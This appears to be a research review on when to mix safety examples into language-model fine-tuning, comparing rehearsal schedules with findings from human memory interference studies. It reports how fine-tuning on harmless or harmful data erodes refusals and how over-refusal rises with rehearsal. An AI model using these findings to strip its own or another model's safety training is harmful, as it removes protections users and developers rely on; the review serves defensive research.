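# When to Rehearse Safety Behavior During Fine-Tuning: Lessons from Spacing and Interference Research

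## What fine-tuning does to safety behavior and what rehearsal is

Rehearsal, or replay, means training a model again on examples of earlier behavior while it learns something new. Developers who adapt a language model to a new task use rehearsal to keep the model refusing harmful requests, because training on the new task alone often weakens those refusals. They add safety examples to the task data, which show the wanted response to a harmful request or to a harmless request that looks harmful. Researchers have studied in some detail how many safety examples to add and of what kind, but they have paid much less attention to when to use them during training. The common default is to shuffle them in at random. Psychologists have studied the equivalent question about human practice for more than a century.

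### Training in outline

A large language model is first pretrained to predict the next word or word fragment across an enormous body of text. A pretrained model can continue almost any text, but it has no settled habit of declining requests. Developers add that habit through safety training, in which they show the model harmful requests paired with refusals, or reward the responses that human raters prefer, until it turns down a request for malware and still answers ordinary questions. Fine-tuning here means further training of a safety-trained model on a smaller set of examples, such as legal questions or Python code. Any damage to safety is then in the fine-tuned copy and not in the released original, so the person who did the fine-tuning is usually best placed to measure it, as Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SafeTune*.

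All of these stages change the model's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine its output, and they do it through many small gradient steps. At each step the training program takes a handful of examples, the batch, and measures how poorly the model predicts the wanted responses. This measure is the loss. The program then works out which way each weight should move to reduce the loss, and moves it a little:

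θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η(t) · ∇L(θ(t), B(t))

θ(t) is the weights at step t, B(t) is the batch, ∇L is the gradient of the loss, and η(t) is the learning rate, which scales the size of the step. An epoch is one full pass through the training data. Developers commonly lower the learning rate during a run, so early batches move the weights further than late ones. If the batch contains only tax questions, no term in the formula preserves refusals, so the model keeps refusing as before only if the update for tax questions happens not to change that behavior.

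Full fine-tuning changes every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a very common method that needs fewer computing resources, freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to add to them. It replaces a weight matrix W with W + (α/r)·BA, where the matrix B has only r columns, the matrix A has only r rows, and α is a scaling constant. For a W with 4,096 rows and columns and r = 16, A and B together contain 131,072 numbers, under 1% of the 16.8 million in W.

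### Harmless data, weaker refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) provided the first clear evidence in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned two safety-trained models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, for one epoch on Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave each model 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 grade the responses from 1 to 5. The share of responses with the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Fine-tuning on Dolly, another harmless dataset, did somewhat less damage. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the models less safe, but extra epochs did not necessarily.

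Newer models have the same weakness. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples for five epochs in batches of 20, a total of 25 gradient steps. The share of harmful requests that the model carried out rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. The training was crude, though, and damaged more than safety. The learning rate was two and a half times the one Qi and colleagues used for Llama-2, and the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. The LoRA runs are closer to what a careful developer would do. In those runs, the share of harmful requests carried out was 2.4% after 100 examples, lower than at the start, but 44.8% after 5,000, even though the MMLU score had dropped by only about three points. The same LoRA training on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B raised the share only from 7.3% to 9.1% after 5,000 examples.

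The content of the harmless data also matters a good deal. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) gave a Llama-2 model safety training and then fine-tuned copies of it on different tasks. The copy that learned school mathematics carried out 66.0% of harmful requests, compared with 46.4% for the copy that learned to write code and 6.2% for the copy that learned to label film reviews as positive or negative. Ordinary business data can also weaken refusals. In *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, open chat models were trained on 5,000 real message pairs from a booking-support service, and their rate of strong refusals on a set of adversarial prompts fell from 42.6% to single digits.

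Some measurements show little or no lasting loss of safety. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four open models on five harmless datasets for five epochs each. Harmful responses generally increased over the first two epochs and then declined. The two 8-billion-parameter models ended roughly where they had started, and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model ended safer than it began. Models trained on multiple-choice questions sometimes answered a harmful request with a single letter, and the automatic judge marked many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. Fine-tuning often erodes safety, but the measured loss depends on the model, the data, the training recipe and the judge. Nearly all of the evidence comes from models that are small by 2026 standards.

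When choosing the timing of rehearsal, when safety declines during a run matters as much as how far it declines by the end. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tracked Qwen3-8B throughout fine-tuning on 5,000 Dolly examples. They measured how far its weights drifted toward those of a copy trained on harmful responses, and used a separate reward model to score the safety of its answers. Early in the run, the weights drifted quickly, but the safety score fell only from about 5.0 to 4.0. Later, the drift slowed and the score fell below 1.0. A developer who tested this model early would have found little wrong, and safety examples placed at the start would have come before most of the decline.

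Screening the training data helps only partly. Standard content filters look for harmful text, but Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Follow the Gradient* that the examples that erode safety look harmless. Their filter compares gradients instead of text. They used it to remove a fifth of a large instruction dataset, which cut the success of one automated attack by up to 22% and left the models' abilities mostly intact. But the removed examples included arithmetic word problems and plain coding tasks, which a developer training a model for arithmetic or coding can't easily do without. Adding safety examples doesn't require removing any of the task data.

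### Two rates, not one

The harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful test requests that the model carries out. Papers usually call it the attack success rate, even when the test uses plain requests rather than attacks. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless test requests that the model refuses. Researchers measure it on requests that sound harmful but aren't, such as asking how to kill a computer process.

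Either rate is easy to improve alone. A model that refuses everything has a harmful compliance rate of zero and is useless. Seth and colleagues note that average refusal rates cannot distinguish proper refusal from indiscriminate refusal, so they score alarming but harmless prompts separately. The problem also occurs in practice. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained two models on three harmless tasks in succession, with and without rehearsal. The table gives their averages over three task orders, though the order changed the results considerably.

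| Model and training | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, before fine-tuning | 52.1% | 13.0% |
| Mistral-7B, tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% |
| Mistral-7B, tasks with rehearsal | 1.0% | 66.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, before fine-tuning | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Llama-3-8B, tasks only | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Llama-3-8B, tasks with rehearsal | 1.2% | 77.2% |

Rehearsal nearly eliminated Mistral's harmful compliance, but the model then refused two thirds of the harmless test requests. Task training greatly reduced Llama's over-refusal, but only because it made both models less likely to refuse any request, harmful or not. A rehearsal schedule that lowers one of these rates may likewise have only changed how readily the model refuses requests in general, which can be detected only by measuring both rates.

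### One dose, six schedules

In that experiment, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado shuffled 500 safety examples together with 5,000 examples of each task. The running example below uses the same numbers but a simpler setup, with one epoch, batches of 10, and a learning rate that falls linearly to zero. Its 5,500 examples take 550 steps.

The dose is the number of safety examples the model sees in a run, counting repeats. Here it is 500; three epochs over the same data would make it 1,500. The schedule is the placing of that dose across the steps. An experiment that changes the schedule and keeps the dose fixed is a matched-dose comparison, and it is the only kind that can isolate the effect of timing. The same 500 safety examples allow very different schedules:

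| Schedule | Where the safety examples go | Average learning rate on them, as a share of the starting rate |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled | At random over all 550 steps | 50% |
| First | The first 50 steps, before any task training | 95% |
| Even blocks | Ten steps each after task steps 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 | 41% |
| Widening blocks | Ten steps each after task steps 33, 67, 133, 233 and 500 | 60% |
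| Last | The last 50 steps | 5% |
| Triggered | Ten steps whenever a test shows a loss of safety, up to 500 examples | Varies with the run |

The right-hand column follows from simple arithmetic. Because the learning rate falls throughout, a safety example in the last 50 steps moves the weights about a twentieth as far as one in the first 50, other things being equal. If the "last" schedule did badly with the same dose of safety examples, the cause might be the smaller weight updates rather than the examples' position.

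Shuffling differs from the block schedules in batch composition as well as timing. A shuffled batch contains 0.9 safety examples on average, and nearly two batches in five contain none. When a batch does contain one, the training program averages its gradient with those of the task examples and takes a single step. In a block, ten safety examples fill the whole batch, so they alone determine the step. The cleanest comparison in the table is between even and widening blocks, because both use batches made up entirely of safety examples and end the run with the same ten steps, although their average learning rates still differ.

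Under the triggered schedule, a run in which the test never shows a loss of safety behavior would use no safety examples. To compare the schedules at the same dose, the experimenter has to use the leftover examples somewhere in the run or reduce the dose of the other schedules to match.

### Why look to memory research

Alssum and colleagues treat safety training as a first task and the user's data as a second. They treat the loss of safety as catastrophic forgetting, the severe loss of earlier learning that occurs in neural networks trained on one task after another. The problem then resembles a classic memory experiment in which a person learns one list of words, then another, and then takes a test on the first. Psychologists have found that the second list weakens memory for the first (retroactive interference), that people remember more when study sessions are spread over time than when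 the same sessions are massed together (the spacing effect), and that mixing several kinds of material in practice often works better than finishing one kind before starting the next (interleaving). Much of this work holds the amount of practice fixed and varies only its timing, a comparison that safety research mostly lacks.

The resemblance between human forgetting and a model's loss of safety behavior may still be shallow. Qi and colleagues suggested forgetting as one possible cause of the damage, and a built-in tension between helpfulness and harmlessness as another. If that tension causes most of the damage, the choice of safety examples could matter far more than their timing. People also forget overnight without studying anything new, whereas a model's weights don't change between training steps. And word-list experiments test people on words they studied, while safety tests use harmful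 requests the model has never seen. Memory research can suggest which schedules to try, but only experiments on models can show whether any of them protects refusals.

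## Retroactive interference and the loss of safety behavior

Psychologists usually study retroactive interference, the weakening of earlier learning by later learning, with word pairs. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes a well-known experiment by Barnes and Underwood in which people learned A–B pairs, answering each nonsense syllable with an adjective, such as *dax* with *regal*. They then learned A–C pairs, which joined the same syllables to new adjectives, and their memory for the first adjectives gradually declined. To show that the second list causes such a decline, an experimenter needs a control group that learns only the A–B pairs and takes the same test.

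*Test delay and change awareness moderate retroactive and proactive memory effects* describes a stricter control, where the second list also includes pairs with a new cue and a new response (C–D pairs). Interference is then the extra forgetting of first-list pairs whose cue reappears with a different response.

A model's refusals fit this scheme if a harmful request counts as A and a refusal as B. Training the model to carry out harmful requests then teaches A–C pairs, while training it on tax questions teaches C–D pairs, which should interfere less. But tax questions and harmful requests are both instructions from a user, and in ordinary task data the response to an instruction is nearly always to carry it out. A model needs no separate control group, because its harmful compliance rate before fine-tuning is also the rate it would have had without fine-tuning.

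### What the early experiments found

Müller and Pilzecker named the phenomenon in 1900. According to MacLeod, in *Interference theory*, two groups in their experiments studied a list of paired nonsense syllables. One group then studied a second list or, in some experiments, described three landscape paintings. The other group had no task before the test and remembered the syllables better. Müller and Pilzecker thought that a new memory needs time to settle and is vulnerable until then. Later experiments partly supported this idea. In 1924, Spencer found more interference when the second activity began after 9 seconds than after 20 minutes, although Robinson had found no difference between delays of 5, 10 and 15 minutes.

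The experiments also have to rule out other causes of forgetting, such as decay, which is loss through the passage of time alone. Decay was the usual explanation until the 1930s, and it is hard to separate from interference because people keep having experiences as time passes. In 1924 Jenkins and Dallenbach had two students live and sleep in the laboratory, and the students forgot much less while asleep than while awake. Decay can't explain why a model stops refusing, because the model's weights don't change between training steps.

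In proactive interference, the opposite effect, earlier learning impairs later learning. MacLeod traces its study to Bergström, who in 1893 timed people sorting 80 cards into piles by the word or picture on them. When he rearranged the piles, the second sort took considerably longer, and people kept reaching for the old locations. The equivalent for a model would be safety training that makes a new task harder to learn.

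In conditioning research, extinction is the weakening of a learned response when the old situation recurs without its usual outcome. For example, a rat that has learned to press a lever for food presses less and less once the food stops coming. Retroactive interference differs in that the person is learning something else. Fine-tuning on harmless data is not extinction, because the harmful requests never appear.

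Müller and Pilzecker also claimed that the similarity of the old and new material made no difference. Ranschburg disputed this in 1905, and Robinson tested it more thoroughly in 1920. He had 15 people study four-digit numbers for three minutes and then spend three minutes on another activity. Their recall was considerably worse after studying more four-digit numbers than after any of the other activities, including multiplying four-digit numbers, studying poetry and reading prose. Robinson concluded that interference depends on similarity, but he later doubted that anyone could measure similarity well enough to study the relationship properly. Very different material can also interfere, as the landscape paintings showed.

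People can fail to recall something that is still in memory. In 1914, Heine, working in Müller's laboratory, found that a second activity impaired recall of nonsense syllables but never impaired recognition. In a more recent experiment, reported in *Does retrieving a memory insulate it against memory inhibition?*, extra study of competing pairs impaired memory for the first list only when the test used the original cue. With a different cue, people could still retrieve the words. Interference in people also tends to shrink over a day or two.

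### The same design in a network

McCloskey and Cohen applied the sequential design to neural networks in 1989. French reports that they first trained a small network on 17 "ones" facts, the sums from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and from 1 + 2 to 1 + 9, until it answered them all correctly. They then trained it on 17 "twos" facts and kept testing it on the ones. Within one to five learning trials on the twos, its score on the ones fell from 100% to 20%. After five more trials it was 1%, and after 15 trials the network got none right. McCloskey and Cohen also tried a design closer to Barnes and Underwood's, and the loss was again sudden, whereas human forgetting had been gradual. They called this catastrophic interference. Their test was strict, however, and later researchers found that such networks could often relearn the old material quickly, an effect called savings.

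French attributed most of the loss to overlap. A network of this type stores everything in one set of weights, so if old and new inputs activate many of the same internal units, changing the weights for the new inputs also changes the answers to the old ones. Early remedies mostly tried to reduce the overlap. In the same period, McRae and Hetherington found that catastrophic interference disappeared when they first trained a network on random samples from a highly structured domain, because new examples then resembled what the network had already learned and required little change. Pretraining on an enormous body of text might protect a language model in a similar way, but any such protection is far from complete. The review *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) still describes deep networks as almost entirely unable to learn one thing after another the way people do.

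### How one task step changes the safety loss

The gradient step from the previous section shows why overlap matters. Let L_S be the loss on safety examples and g_S its gradient, the list of numbers showing how L_S changes as each weight increases. Let g_T be the gradient of the task loss. A batch that contains only task examples moves the weights by

Δθ = −η · g_T

For a small step, the change in any smooth function is approximately its gradient multiplied by the step. The safety loss therefore becomes

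L_S(θ + Δθ) ≈ L_S(θ) + g_S · Δθ = L_S(θ) − η (g_S · g_T)

The dot product g_S · g_T multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the products. The task step also reduces the safety loss if the sum is positive, and increases it if the sum is negative. If the two gradients involve entirely different weights, every product is zero and the step has no effect on safety to this order of approximation.

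If a model has two weights, a learning rate of 0.01, g_S = (2, −1) and g_T = (−1, 3), the dot product is 2 × (−1) + (−1) × 3 = −5, so the safety loss changes by −0.01 × (−5) = +0.05. A different task with g_T = (1, 2) gives 2 × 1 + (−1) × 2 = 0, so it does not change the safety loss, although its step is about 70% as long as the first task's.

Similarity can therefore protect safety behavior or erode it. When safety examples and task examples activate the same parts of the model, the dot product tends to be large in magnitude, but its sign depends on whether the changes they require are compatible. Task data that included its own polite refusals would probably help, while task data that always complied with similar-sounding requests would do harm.

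The approximation has an important gap. If safety training ran until the safety loss stopped falling, g_S is close to zero and so is the dot product, whatever the task. Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, therefore used the next term in the expansion:

L_S(θ + Δθ) − L_S(θ) ≈ ½ Δθᵀ H Δθ

H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the safety loss curves upward around its minimum. In the two-weight example, the task step is Δθ = (0.01, −0.03). If the curvature is 200 for the first weight and 20 for the second, with no interaction between them, the step adds ½ (200 × 0.0001 + 20 × 0.0009) = 0.019 to the safety loss. Ten steps in the same direction move the weights ten times as far and add a hundred times as much, 1.9. Damage that grows with the square of the distance starts slowly, which may partly explain why the safety of Wang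 and colleagues' Qwen model held up early in fine-tuning and collapsed later.

By the same arithmetic, a rehearsal step on safety examples reduces the safety loss by about η times the squared length of g_S. While the model still responds to those examples exactly as wanted, g_S is tiny and rehearsal changes almost nothing. The same examples produce a larger correction once task training has moved the weights. In practice, g_S is rarely that small at the start, because developers usually rehearse with refusals in someone else's wording, and the model can reduce the loss by copying that wording. The safety loss is also an imperfect measure of harmful compliance, because it can rise for some time before the model switches from refusing a given request to complying with it.

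### Swapping the order of two tasks

If later training interferes with earlier training, a model should get worse at whichever task it learned first. Ung and colleagues tested whether this loss is larger for safety tasks than for others. They started from the pretrained Llama-2-7B without its safety training and paired each of three safety tasks with each of three capability tasks. The safety tasks were judging whether statements about social groups are toxic (ToxiGen), answering questions without falling back on stereotypes (BBQ), and responding gracefully after a conversation has become unsafe (SaFeRDialogues). The capability tasks were answering school science questions and two sets of common-sense questions. Every dataset had 2,261 examples. For each of the nine pairs, they trained the model in both orders and measured how many points its accuracy on the first task fell during training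 on the second.

Each of the nine pairs was trained in both orders, and in every pair the first task lost more when it was the safety task. The average loss was 17.9 points for safety tasks and 3.8 for capability tasks. The bias questions lost the most, 43 points after science training, while SaFeRDialogues never lost more than 4.4. Losses also varied within a task. When common-sense training followed ToxiGen, accuracy fell most on statements about Muslims.

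Part of the difference comes from the tests. The model scored between 91% and 99% on the safety tasks when it had just learned them, but only about 61% on the yes-or-no common-sense questions. Guessing would give 50%, so the common-sense score could fall only about 11 points before reaching chance, whereas the ToxiGen score could fall about 41. None of the safety tasks measured refusal of harmful requests. The experiment shows that order matters for safety-related material, but it is weaker evidence that safety is unusually fragile.

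Ung and colleagues suggested curvature as the explanation. Two of the three safety tasks, ToxiGen and BBQ, ended training in sharper minima than the capability tasks, and sharper minima were associated with more forgetting. A higher learning rate on the second task also increased forgetting, as the formula predicts, because it moves the weights further.

### Six orders of three tasks

A stronger test uses models that already refuse harmful requests. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado fine-tuned such models on code completion, German-language summarization and science questions, in all six possible orders. The table gives the harmful compliance rate on 240 requests after each task in the runs without rehearsal. Mistral started at 52.1% and Llama at 5.8%.

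| Order of tasks | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Code, summaries, questions | 59.2%, 72.5%, 76.2% | 30.4%, 30.4%, 43.3% |
| Summaries, code, questions | 68.3%, 66.2%, 74.6% | 28.7%, 30.4%, 52.1% |
| Code, questions, summaries | 59.2%, 75.0%, 73.8% | 30.4%, 34.6%, 33.8% |
| Questions, code, summaries | 65.4%, 62.5%, 62.5% | 10.4%, 22.1%, 27.9% |
| Summaries, questions, code | 68.3%, 75.8%, 67.1% | 28.7%, 38.8%, 24.6% |
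| Questions, summaries, code | 65.4%, 72.9%, 57.9% | 10.4%, 22.1%, 19.6% |

Both models ended less safe than they began in every order. Averaged over the six orders, the final rate was 68.7% for Mistral and 33.5% for Llama. Google's Gemma-2-9B rose from 2.1% to only 8.5% on average. Mistral and Llama also became less safe when all three stages used code, so the damage does not require a change of task.

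Task order made a large difference. The question-answering stage raised Llama's rate by 4.6 points when it came first, by 4.2 or 10.1 points when it came second, and by 12.9 or 21.7 points when it came last. Comparing the rates after that stage, 10.4% when it came first and an average of 47.7% when it came last, overstates the effect because the second figure includes the effects of the two earlier tasks. The same task data did more damage to a model that other tasks had already changed. This is consistent with the gradient account, since both gradients depend on the current weights, but it means that the harm a task does is not fixed.

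Harmful compliance also sometimes fell during task training that included no safety examples. Training on code as the final task lowered Mistral's rate by 15.0 points when it followed summarization and by 8.7 points when it followed question answering. On Llama, it removed 14.2 of the points that summarization and question answering had added. If each new task simply erased a little more of the old behavior, compliance would not have fallen. Training on code may have restored some refusals, or it may have made the model answer harmful requests in a form that the automatic judge did not count as compliance. The published rates cannot distinguish these explanations.

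Most of these figures come from single training runs, and with 240 requests, differences of two or three points could easily be due to chance. The larger pattern is more reliable. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado repeated the Mistral runs with a different random seed, the runs ending in question answering were again the least safe and those ending in code the safest, though the gap between them shrank from about 13 points to 8.

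### Similarity between safety data and task data

Robinson's finding about similar material has a fairly direct counterpart in safety training. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) built their own safety-trained versions of Llama-2 to control the safety data. They measured how similar the model's internal representation of each available safety example was to its representations of the task examples. They then trained one model on the most similar safety examples, another on the least similar and a third on a random selection, before fine-tuning all of them on the task. The table gives the share of harmful responses after fine-tuning for models trained on 5,000 safety examples. The 13-billion-parameter results come from a later version of the paper. SAMSum is a dataset of chat conversations with summaries.

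| Model and task | Most similar safety data | Random | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, Alpaca | 44.7% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| Llama-2-7B, SAMSum | 39.0% | 36.7% | 35.7% |
| Llama-2-13B, Alpaca | 52.8% | 53.3% | 48.7% |
| Llama-2-13B, SAMSum | 80.3% | 76.3% | 70.0% |

The least similar safety data gave the safest model in every row, which agrees with the human results, but the effect is modest. On the smaller model, the gap between the most and least similar data was only 3 to 5 points, and with 1,000 safety examples, random selection sometimes did worse than the most similar data. On the larger model, some of the gap existed before any task training. At that point, the 13-billion-parameter models with the most similar safety data gave harmful responses 16.7% of the time, compared with 10.3% for those with the least similar data.

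The choice between A–C and C–D training had a much larger effect. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with the full set of safety data started at a rate of 3.3%. Fine-tuning it on 100 pairs of harmful requests and harmful answers (A–C) raised the rate to 64.0%, while fine-tuning it on 52,000 Alpaca examples (C–D) raised the rate to 32.3%.

Hsiung and colleagues also looked at similarity within the task data. They sorted Alpaca into 20 clusters and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 examples from a cluster of requests for lists. The model's harmful response rate rose from zero to 56.3%. Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples that an earlier method had picked for their resemblance to harmful data raised it to only 40.7%. Very similar examples probably have gradients that point in nearly the same direction, so their updates add up, while updates from varied examples partly cancel. If so, a developer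 with narrow, repetitive task data needs rehearsal more than one with the same number of varied examples.

### Is it ordinary forgetting?

Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, argue that ordinary forgetting does not adequately explain why fine-tuned models stop refusing harmful requests. Earlier research had found that refusal depends on a small set of directions in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a request. Asif and Amiri tracked these directions while fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Over the course of training, harmful requests activated the directions less, the directions themselves moved, and more of the change caused by training lay along them, while the model complied with more harmful requests. Asif and Amiri then designed a training method that penalizes changes along these directions, and it kept the rate of harmful compliance close to the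 original model's on several benchmarks.

But their main demonstration used ten harmful examples. This is A–C training, in which the new data directly contradicts the refusals, so damage to the refusal directions is expected. The results don't establish that harmless data, such as tax questions or film reviews, causes the same damage. Their interference score also measures only the fraction of a change that lies along the refusal directions, so a step that strengthened refusal could score as high as one that weakened it.

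Movement of the refusal direction can't by itself explain the loss of safety. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tracked a single refusal direction in each model and measured its cosine similarity to the original, where 1 means no change in direction. In Mistral, the direction moved about as far with rehearsal (a similarity of 0.72) as with task training alone (0.74), even though rehearsal nearly eliminated harmful compliance. Asif and Amiri work with several directions at once, and a fuller measurement of that kind might still distinguish the model trained with rehearsal from the one trained without it.

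The two explanations are also compatible. French traced forgetting in small networks to overlapping internal representations, and a task that disturbs the directions behind refusal would be an example of this. Interference describes how the order of training affects behavior, and changes to the refusal directions may be part of how that effect occurs.

The best evidence for Asif and Amiri's claim that the loss is specific to safety behavior is that the models forget little else. In the six-order experiment, task training without rehearsal lowered performance on the earlier tasks by at most 2.3 points on average, while harmful compliance rose by 16.6 points on Mistral and 27.7 on Llama. The scales are not directly comparable, and refusals may be easier to disrupt than the ability to summarize German. Still, refusals can weaken badly while newly learned skills stay almost intact. A rehearsal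 schedule that works well for coding or translation may therefore fail to protect refusals, so experimenters have to test it on harmful requests.

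## How many safety examples, which ones, and at what learning rate

Any other schedule has to beat random shuffling, which is a strong baseline for harmful compliance and a weaker one for over-refusal. The results of random shuffling depend heavily on the number of safety examples, their content, the training signal the developer takes from them and the learning rate. An experimenter could easily mistake a difference in any of these for an effect of timing.

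### What shuffled mixing achieves

Much of the later work builds on *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, which Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues published in 2023. They rewrote harmful prompts from an Anthropic dataset as instructions, had a language model write safe responses, and mixed the pairs into ordinary instruction data. Alssum and colleagues report that Bianchi's team found safety examples equal to 5% of the task data were enough to preserve safe behavior, and that larger shares could cause over-refusal.

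Alssum and colleagues tested the same recipe under harsher conditions, where harmful requests paired with harmful answers made up a tenth of the user's data. After training on school mathematics data contaminated this way, their Llama-2 model carried out 76.7% of harmful test requests. Mixing in 250 safety examples reduced the rate to 5.8%, and the model's mathematics score fell only from 22.4% to 21.4%.

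Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, measured how the benefit of safety examples grows with their number. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B for three epochs on 20,000 Alpaca examples plus 50 to 1,000 pairs from Bianchi and colleagues' dataset. They chose the pairs either at random or by taking only refusals of harmful requests, spread evenly over categories of harm. The table gives the share of disguised harmful requests that drew an unsafe response. That share was about 58% without any safety examples.

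| Safety examples added | Random choice | Refusals spread over categories |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 100 | 38.7% | 31.4% |
| 150 | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| 500 | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 7.1% | 6.3% |

The harmful compliance rate drops steeply up to 250 safety examples and barely changes after 500. Researchers who compare schedules using many examples will therefore probably find little difference in this rate, even if timing matters a good deal with fewer examples. Over-refusal kept rising as Pham and colleagues added examples.

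Llama-2-7B is the pretrained model without safety training, so some of these models were probably learning to refuse for the first time. In the same experiment on Llama-3, with 100 random safety examples, the pretrained version had an average harm score of 1.80 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 0.83 for the safety-trained version. Developers may therefore need fewer safety examples than the table suggests to preserve refusals in a model that already has them.

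Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, settled on a larger share, 10% of all training examples, which is close to the 9.1% in the running example. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on school mathematics and tested it on harmful requests from the WildJailbreak dataset. Without safety examples, the rate of harmful responses rose from 10.5% to 21.5% in the first 3,000 steps, then only to 22.9% by step 7,000. With 10% safety examples, the rate fell below 1% and stayed there, but with 30% it was 8.1%.

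Fang and colleagues suggest that too much added data blurs the model's safety boundaries. They try to draw half of the safety examples from requests that the model originally answered unsafely, but such requests make up less than a tenth of their pool. Another possible explanation is therefore that they ran out of these requests when they used a larger share of safety examples. They also judged the models only by harmful responses and task accuracy, so they would have missed a rise in over-refusal.

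### Supplied answers or the original model's scores

A safety example can teach a model in more than one way. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado separated two of them in their rehearsal experiment, using the same 500 examples throughout. Their loss was

L = L_task + β · L_answers + α · L_scores

L_answers is the ordinary loss for predicting the response supplied with the example. L_scores is the mean squared difference between the current and original models' logits (the scores a model gives to every candidate for the next word fragment) on the same text. Setting α and β to 0 or 1 switches each signal off or on. The table gives averages over three task orders, with over-refusal measured on a deliberately hard set of harmless requests.

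| Signal from the safety examples | Mistral, harmful compliance | Mistral, over-refusal | Llama-3, harmful compliance | Llama-3, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no fine-tuning | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Supplied answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Original model's scores | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Matching the original scores kept each model's behavior roughly where it started, so Mistral still complied with about half of all harmful requests. Training on the supplied answers went well beyond restoring the original behavior. On XSTest, an easier set of harmless requests, it raised Llama's over-refusal from 4.8% to 24.9%, while score matching left it at 4.5%. A control run kept the safety examples in their usual places in the batches but excluded them from the loss. Mistral's harmful compliance then averaged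 71.2%, close to the 69.6% of ordinary task training, so the change in batching did not produce the improvement.

These differences are very large for runs with the same examples, dose and shuffling. Comparing a schedule that uses supplied answers with one that uses score matching would therefore reveal almost nothing about timing.

The choice of signal also determines whether early rehearsal can work. Before any task training, the model is identical to the original, so L_scores and its gradient are both zero. If the "first" schedule in the running example used score matching, its safety examples would have no effect. Supplied answers have an effect from the first step because their wording is unfamiliar to the model.

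The mix of safety examples matters even when the total stays at 500. The main set contained 350 harmful requests with refusals and 150 harmless requests with helpful answers (70:30). Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also tried a 50:50 set on Mistral with both signals enabled, but only for two task orders.

| Order of tasks | Ratio | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal, hard set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, summaries, code | 70:30 | 8.3% | 58.8% |
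| Questions, summaries, code | 50:50 | 13.8% | 48.0% |
| Summaries, code, questions | 70:30 | 6.7% | 64.6% |
| Summaries, code, questions | 50:50 | 7.9% | 50.0% |

Over-refusal fell by 11 to 15 points and harmful compliance rose by 1 to 6. Two runs can't establish the best ratio, but they show that a schedule has to keep the same mix of harmful and harmless requests throughout. If the last block contained mostly refusals, the effect of that mix could easily look like an effect of the block's position.

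Score matching did much better in Alssum and colleagues' experiments, where it reduced the harmful compliance of a mathematics-trained Llama-2 model from 66.0% to 0.5% and lowered its mathematics performance by about three points. They had just given the model thorough safety training, so the scores it had to match presumably came from a safe model, whereas Mistral's did not.

They also tested a method that uses the dot product from the previous section directly. Whenever the task gradient g_T and the safety gradient g_S conflict, so that g_S · g_T is negative, the training program removes the conflicting part:

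g_T ← g_T − (g_S · g_T / ‖g_S‖²) · g_S

In the earlier two-weight example, g_S = (2, −1) and g_T = (−1, 3), and their dot product is −5. The squared length of g_S is 5, so the corrected gradient is (−1, 3) + (2, −1) = (1, 2), which no longer changes the safety loss. This method kept harmful compliance below 2% on all three harmless tasks. When a tenth of the data was harmful, the rate was between 6.8% and 16.6%.

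### Which examples help

Adding the wrong safety data can make a model less safe. Fang and colleagues compared their own data with two public datasets, Aegis and BeaverTails, all at a 10% share. The table gives the average rate of harmful responses over five tasks.

| Safety data | OLMo2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95% | 6.28% | 16.41% | 45.54% |
| BeaverTails | 14.01% | 31.60% | 42.21% | 43.42% |
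| Aegis | 2.53% | 3.62% | 11.78% | 12.81% |
| Self-generated | 0.50% | 0.58% | 10.70% | 13.68% |

To make the self-generated data, they prompted each model to write requests on safety topics and then answer them. They filtered out odd, repetitive and irrelevant requests, used a separate safety classifier to find unsafe answers, and replaced those answers with safe ones. For OLMo2, whose developers published its training data, they also rehearsed with the original safety examples, which gave a result of 0.60%, about the same as with self-generated data.

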